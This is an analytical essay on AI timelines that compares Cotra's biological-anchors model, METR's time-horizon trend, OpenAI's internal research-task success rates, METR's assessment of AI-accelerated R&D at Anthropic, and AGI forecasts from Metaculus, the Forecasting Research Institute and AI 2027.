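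Most people who discuss the subject now expect strong AI earlier than that, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes the model's late date mainly to underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on one study of image classifiers, but their efficiency increased about threefold each year. When John Crox put the later growth figures into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, the result was 2030.

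On this account, the horizon mattered little because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. This holds for Cotra's average because she spread her weight over both extremes, but the horizon would matter to someone confident about one of them. The typical figures for short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, a gap that would take nine years to cover at the growth Cotra expected and about five at the later rate.

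Astral Codex Ten also rules out the shortest horizon, on the grounds that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the length of task on which a model needs feedback in training, not the length of task it can do. A model might learn from feedback every second and then work well for a day. How much longer its tasks can be than the intervals between feedback depends on how well it generalises, and METR's measurements are relevant to this.

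### What longer time horizons measure

To estimate a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time), METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.9. Its chance of success is about 78% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks, 35% on eight-hour tasks and 11% on tasks that take a working week, so it can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon.

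METR's published readings run from GPT-2 to the models of 2026:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | a few seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

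METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. Its January table gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and later estimates by METR's readers and by AI companies cluster around four months. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been using a small share of their computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount faster than their total computation. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share, the computation used for it can grow only about as fast as the total.

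The task suite has also become too easy to give precise measurements. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite had few tasks that long. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

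### Whether short training carries over to long work

The trend at first seems to be strong evidence that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. Pre-training gives a language model feedback on each token, a fraction of a subjective second apart. GPT-4 had little other training by today's standards, yet it could complete half of the tasks that took people several minutes. If *H* had to equal the length of the task, training it to do this would have taken hundreds of times as much computation.

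Text records long pieces of work, which partly explains the transfer. A model that predicts each line of a long proof gets feedback on every line, even if the proof took a mathematician weeks. This suggests that developers can avoid much of the computation Cotra feared long tasks would require, wherever people have written down how they did the work.

Task length may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. If a model has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it will get through about 13.5 hours half the time. If the chance falls to 2.5%, it will get through about 27 hours. Its time horizon doubles because it has become more reliable at what it already did, without learning anything specific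 to longer work.

A few experiments directly test whether what models learn at one length transfers to another. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used tasks with identical rules that differed only in how many actions they required. Training on the longer versions was unstable, because the model rarely produced a successful sequence of actions and the training could not identify which actions had earned the reward. Training with shorter horizons was more stable, and the resulting models also did better on longer versions of the same task. *Reasoning Cache* describes a method that alternates between generating reasoning and summarising it. With this method, models could use reasoning ten times longer than any in their training.

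These results support the assumption that developers can train mostly on short tasks. But in both cases only the length of the tasks changed. A week of managing a building project differs from an hour of it in more than the number of steps, because mistakes made on Monday may not show until Friday and the client may change the plans in between.

The recent part of METR's trend is harder to interpret, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks. If a developer trains a model on thousands of software tasks lasting several hours and METR then tests it on other such tasks, a longer horizon may show only that the training covered tasks of that length. This would be local generalisation in Chollet's sense. The trend could continue for years without showing how well models would do on long tasks in law or management.

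In a written exchange from 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily developers could keep lengthening the training tasks. Ngo expected open-ended training to be a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and sufficiently rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky thought environments would not hold progress back much, since posing a hard problem generally takes less effort than solving it. He seems to have been right about software and mathematics, but Ngo's concern still applies to work whose results nobody can check quickly.

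### Benchmarks and real research tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people treat a measure of software engineering as a measure of how soon AI will replace knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called the METR graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Both claims can be right, since the best available benchmark may still be narrow.

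METR's November update gives some direct evidence on this, because it included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, though Newsroom America gives no figures for the gap. A model can work on software for many hours and still fail to design a test that METR's researchers would want to use.

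Companies' records of their own work offer another comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its research tasks without help. Fitting METR's formula to these success rates, and treating the tasks as three and six hours long, gives the horizons in the last two rows:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
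| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two points in each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. It still agrees with two claims that seem to conflict. The horizon doubled in about five months at a 50% success rate but barely grew at an 80% success rate. The growth at 50% is close to the pace of METR's trend, though the horizon itself is far shorter than the 16 hours METR found on its own suite.

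In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasises the higher success rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and concludes that benchmark-based forecasts have misjudged the pace as well as the level. He blames the choice of tasks, since benchmarks need work that a program can mark right or wrong, and work inside a company is messier.

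OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests why reliability lags. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If success depends on the kind of task as well as its length, a model that completes many long tasks will still fail some short ones. Its 80% horizon then stays low until it improves at the kinds of task it is bad at. If a system generalised well, its success rates should not differ so much between neighbouring parts of the same job.

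### Whether language models are general enough

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), eggsyntax argued that the case for short timelines depends on whether language models can reason in unfamiliar situations. Models at the time did badly at scheduling, ARC-AGI puzzles and planning how to stack blocks. He asked whether this weakness was real, whether larger models would overcome it and, if not, whether added tools and software could make up for it. If the weakness was real and none of these would fix it, forecasters could not predict strong AI by extending trend lines, because those lines measured something other than the ability to reason in unfamiliar situations.

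He changed his mind considerably within months. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), he saw the results of OpenAI's o1-preview on similar problems as significant evidence that language models could reason generally, which made short timelines more plausible.

Progress since then supports that revision as far as those tests go. The best models have almost mastered both sets of ARC-AGI puzzles and can win unfamiliar games efficiently. But the argument about coverage applies to his evidence too. Once a kind of puzzle becomes well known as something models cannot do, developers have a reason to train on it. His original question therefore narrows to whether models can do well at kinds of reasoning that nobody has singled out as a test.

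### A step or a slope

Forecasters who extend a trend also assume that generality arrives gradually. Ngo defended this view in his exchange with Yudkowsky, arguing that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. In his view, a system that memorises more and more patterns has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of the world.

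Yudkowsky replied that one could accept all this, including that the spectrum is real, and still doubt that networks like GPT-3 would reach the far end of it. Each kind of network might reach a limit to how deep its patterns go, as earlier kinds did, before its many overlapping patterns added up to what people achieve with far fewer.

Their main evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Only people build rockets, which looks like the result of a sharp change in how the mind works. Ngo thinks such a change is unlikely, because the two species have similar brains and separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned them. He suggests that chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but that evolution never directed it towards technology because they had no culture in which inventions could accumulate. Language models learn from human culture from the start,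 so he expects no sudden gain from culture later.

Ngo therefore predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while falling short of full generality. He expected Yudkowsky to disagree, but Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis before AI became dangerous enough to end the world. He was not comfortable with one that could design tiny machines that factories made of proteins would build, and called the two tasks "legitimately different orders of problem".

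The proof that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 therefore does not settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both had allowed for such a result. It fits Ngo's prediction that ability in single domains would rise very high before systems became general, and it does not contradict Yudkowsky's belief that something essential could still be missing. Evidence that favours one view over the other has to come from domains where a system's work is harder to check.

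Ruthenis thinks a system becomes general suddenly, when it gains the ability to invent abstract concepts and build further concepts on top of them. It can then work in an unfamiliar field without new training. Until then, it needs outside feedback, such as trial and error, to refine its rules of thumb. He expects concept-building to accelerate, because each new concept makes others easier to reach. If he is right, METR's trend could look smooth until shortly before strong AI and then stop being a useful guide.

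Ruthenis also doubts that any test could give a clear warning. Suppose researchers train a system only on science up to a certain date and ask it to make later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the system may succeed by combining ideas that were already close together. If they came up to eighty years later, most people would fail as well, although Ruthenis considers people general. A useful test would need discoveries between these extremes, and nobody knows how to choose them.

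A critic can accept that such a threshold exists without expecting a jump. AI already speeds up research that produces better AI, so a system that invents its own concepts would add one feedback loop to others already running. Ruthenis needs a further reason to think the new loop would be much stronger than the existing ones.

A continuous change could also look like a step from outside. Suppose each new idea a system has leads on average to *r* further ideas. One initial idea then leads to 1/(1 − *r*) ideas in all, counting itself:

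| *r* | Ideas in total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | no limit |

If *r* rises steadily by 0.1 a year, progress looks modest for several years and then explodes. This would fit both Ngo's view, because the system itself changed gradually, and Ruthenis's, because its achievements changed abruptly. The small networks that learned regression behaved a little like this. Their performance improved smoothly, but the effect of further training reversed at a threshold. Nobody has a way to measure anything like *r* in a language model.

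### An indirect route through AI research

A system might bring about strong AI without generalising well itself. Programming and machine-learning experiments give fairly quick feedback, so developers can train models for them directly. A model that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could help find a learning method that generalises better, which developers could use to build a different system. This is close to Drexler's idea of a service that develops other services.

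METR gathered some evidence on how much such models speed up research by spending eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, but is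 confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.) The scores METR used included those of three internal models more capable than any Anthropic had released.

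The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

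Such calculations depend heavily on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose strong AI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace. If research runs at a constant twice that pace, it will take five years. If research runs at twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it will take two and a half.

A company does not speed up by as much as its individual researchers do. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, though METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Suppose AI makes half of all research work twelve times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The research then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the first half took no time, the research would go only twice as fast. A larger speed-up would require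 AI to take over some of the other half.

The remaining work is probably the part that needs most judgement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers instead of working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. OpenAI also says that people are still central to its research. Choosing a research direction resembles designing an evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' work on evaluation design useful.

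The indirect route also needs more than faster research. METR points out that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. If a company uses its faster research to build more environments for mathematics and code, its benchmark scores will rise twice as fast while its models generalise no further than before. To find a method that generalises better, researchers would have to test candidates on unfamiliar kinds of work, where results arrive slowly and people have to spend time checking them. AI could speed up many of the experiments without removing that delay.

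METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in this and changed its view several times during the review. The indirect route is therefore plausible. On this route, strong AI depends less on whether today's models generalise, but it still depends on research skill carrying over from well-defined experiments to choosing what to try.

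### What current forecasts count as AGI

The gap between benchmarks and real work can be expressed in dates. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin serious recursive self-improvement. One working month, about 167 hours, can serve as the target.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Date reached |
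|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite: 16 hours in March 2026 | 3.4 | 4 months | spring 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks: 2 hours 21 minutes in October 2026 | 6.2 | 5 months | spring 2029 |

The two dates are two years apart, mostly because the calculations start from different figures. Starting from METR's figure means assuming that skill at METR's tasks carries over fully to research inside a company, an assumption that isn't needed with OpenAI's figure. Both calculations treat a 50% success rate as enough. If the work needed 80% reliability, the slow growth at that level would put the date much later, perhaps too far off for a straight-line extrapolation to be meaningful.

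The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on this kind of extrapolation. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a plausible early scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The project's April 2026 update put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Zvi reckons the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks real work is falling further behind it. The scenario takes the indirect route, in which a system must first become excellent at AI research and then gains its remaining abilities from the research that follows.

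The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, and a separate group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), when AGI will arrive. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

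Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger standard of general AI. In July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker standard requires a system to hold a convincing conversation, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well at school-level mathematics and learn an old Atari game. The stronger one also requires it to pass a much tougher conversation test, show expert knowledge, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions.

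| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | What it assumes about generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | One model that makes growth ten times faster | 2050 | Some training on long tasks, with weight on a wide range of lengths |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | AI that automates AI research | 2027, as a scenario | Skill at checkable research is enough to find the rest |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that passes four tests | August 2028 | A single system must do all of them |
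| Metaculus, stronger question | One system that passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 | Skill must extend to handling objects |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | No occupation may lag behind |

The last-column entries for Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are based on their definitions, because neither asks forecasters for a theory of how AI will learn. Metaculus requires a single integrated system, so a collection of specialists like Drexler's would not count, however much work it could do. But its tests are few and public, so developers could train a system for each of them, and that system could meet the standard in 2032 and still be unable to learn hospital billing.

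The Institute's standard is the closest to strong AI, and because it covers every occupation, it is sensitive to uneven ability. If skills carried over well, the last occupation would be automated soon after the average one, and a date in the 2040s would be hard to reconcile with the present pace of progress. If each occupation needs its own data, a few that leave little written record could delay the date until many years after AI had automated most office work. Forecasters could therefore agree about everything that METR and OpenAI have measured and still give dates two decades apart.
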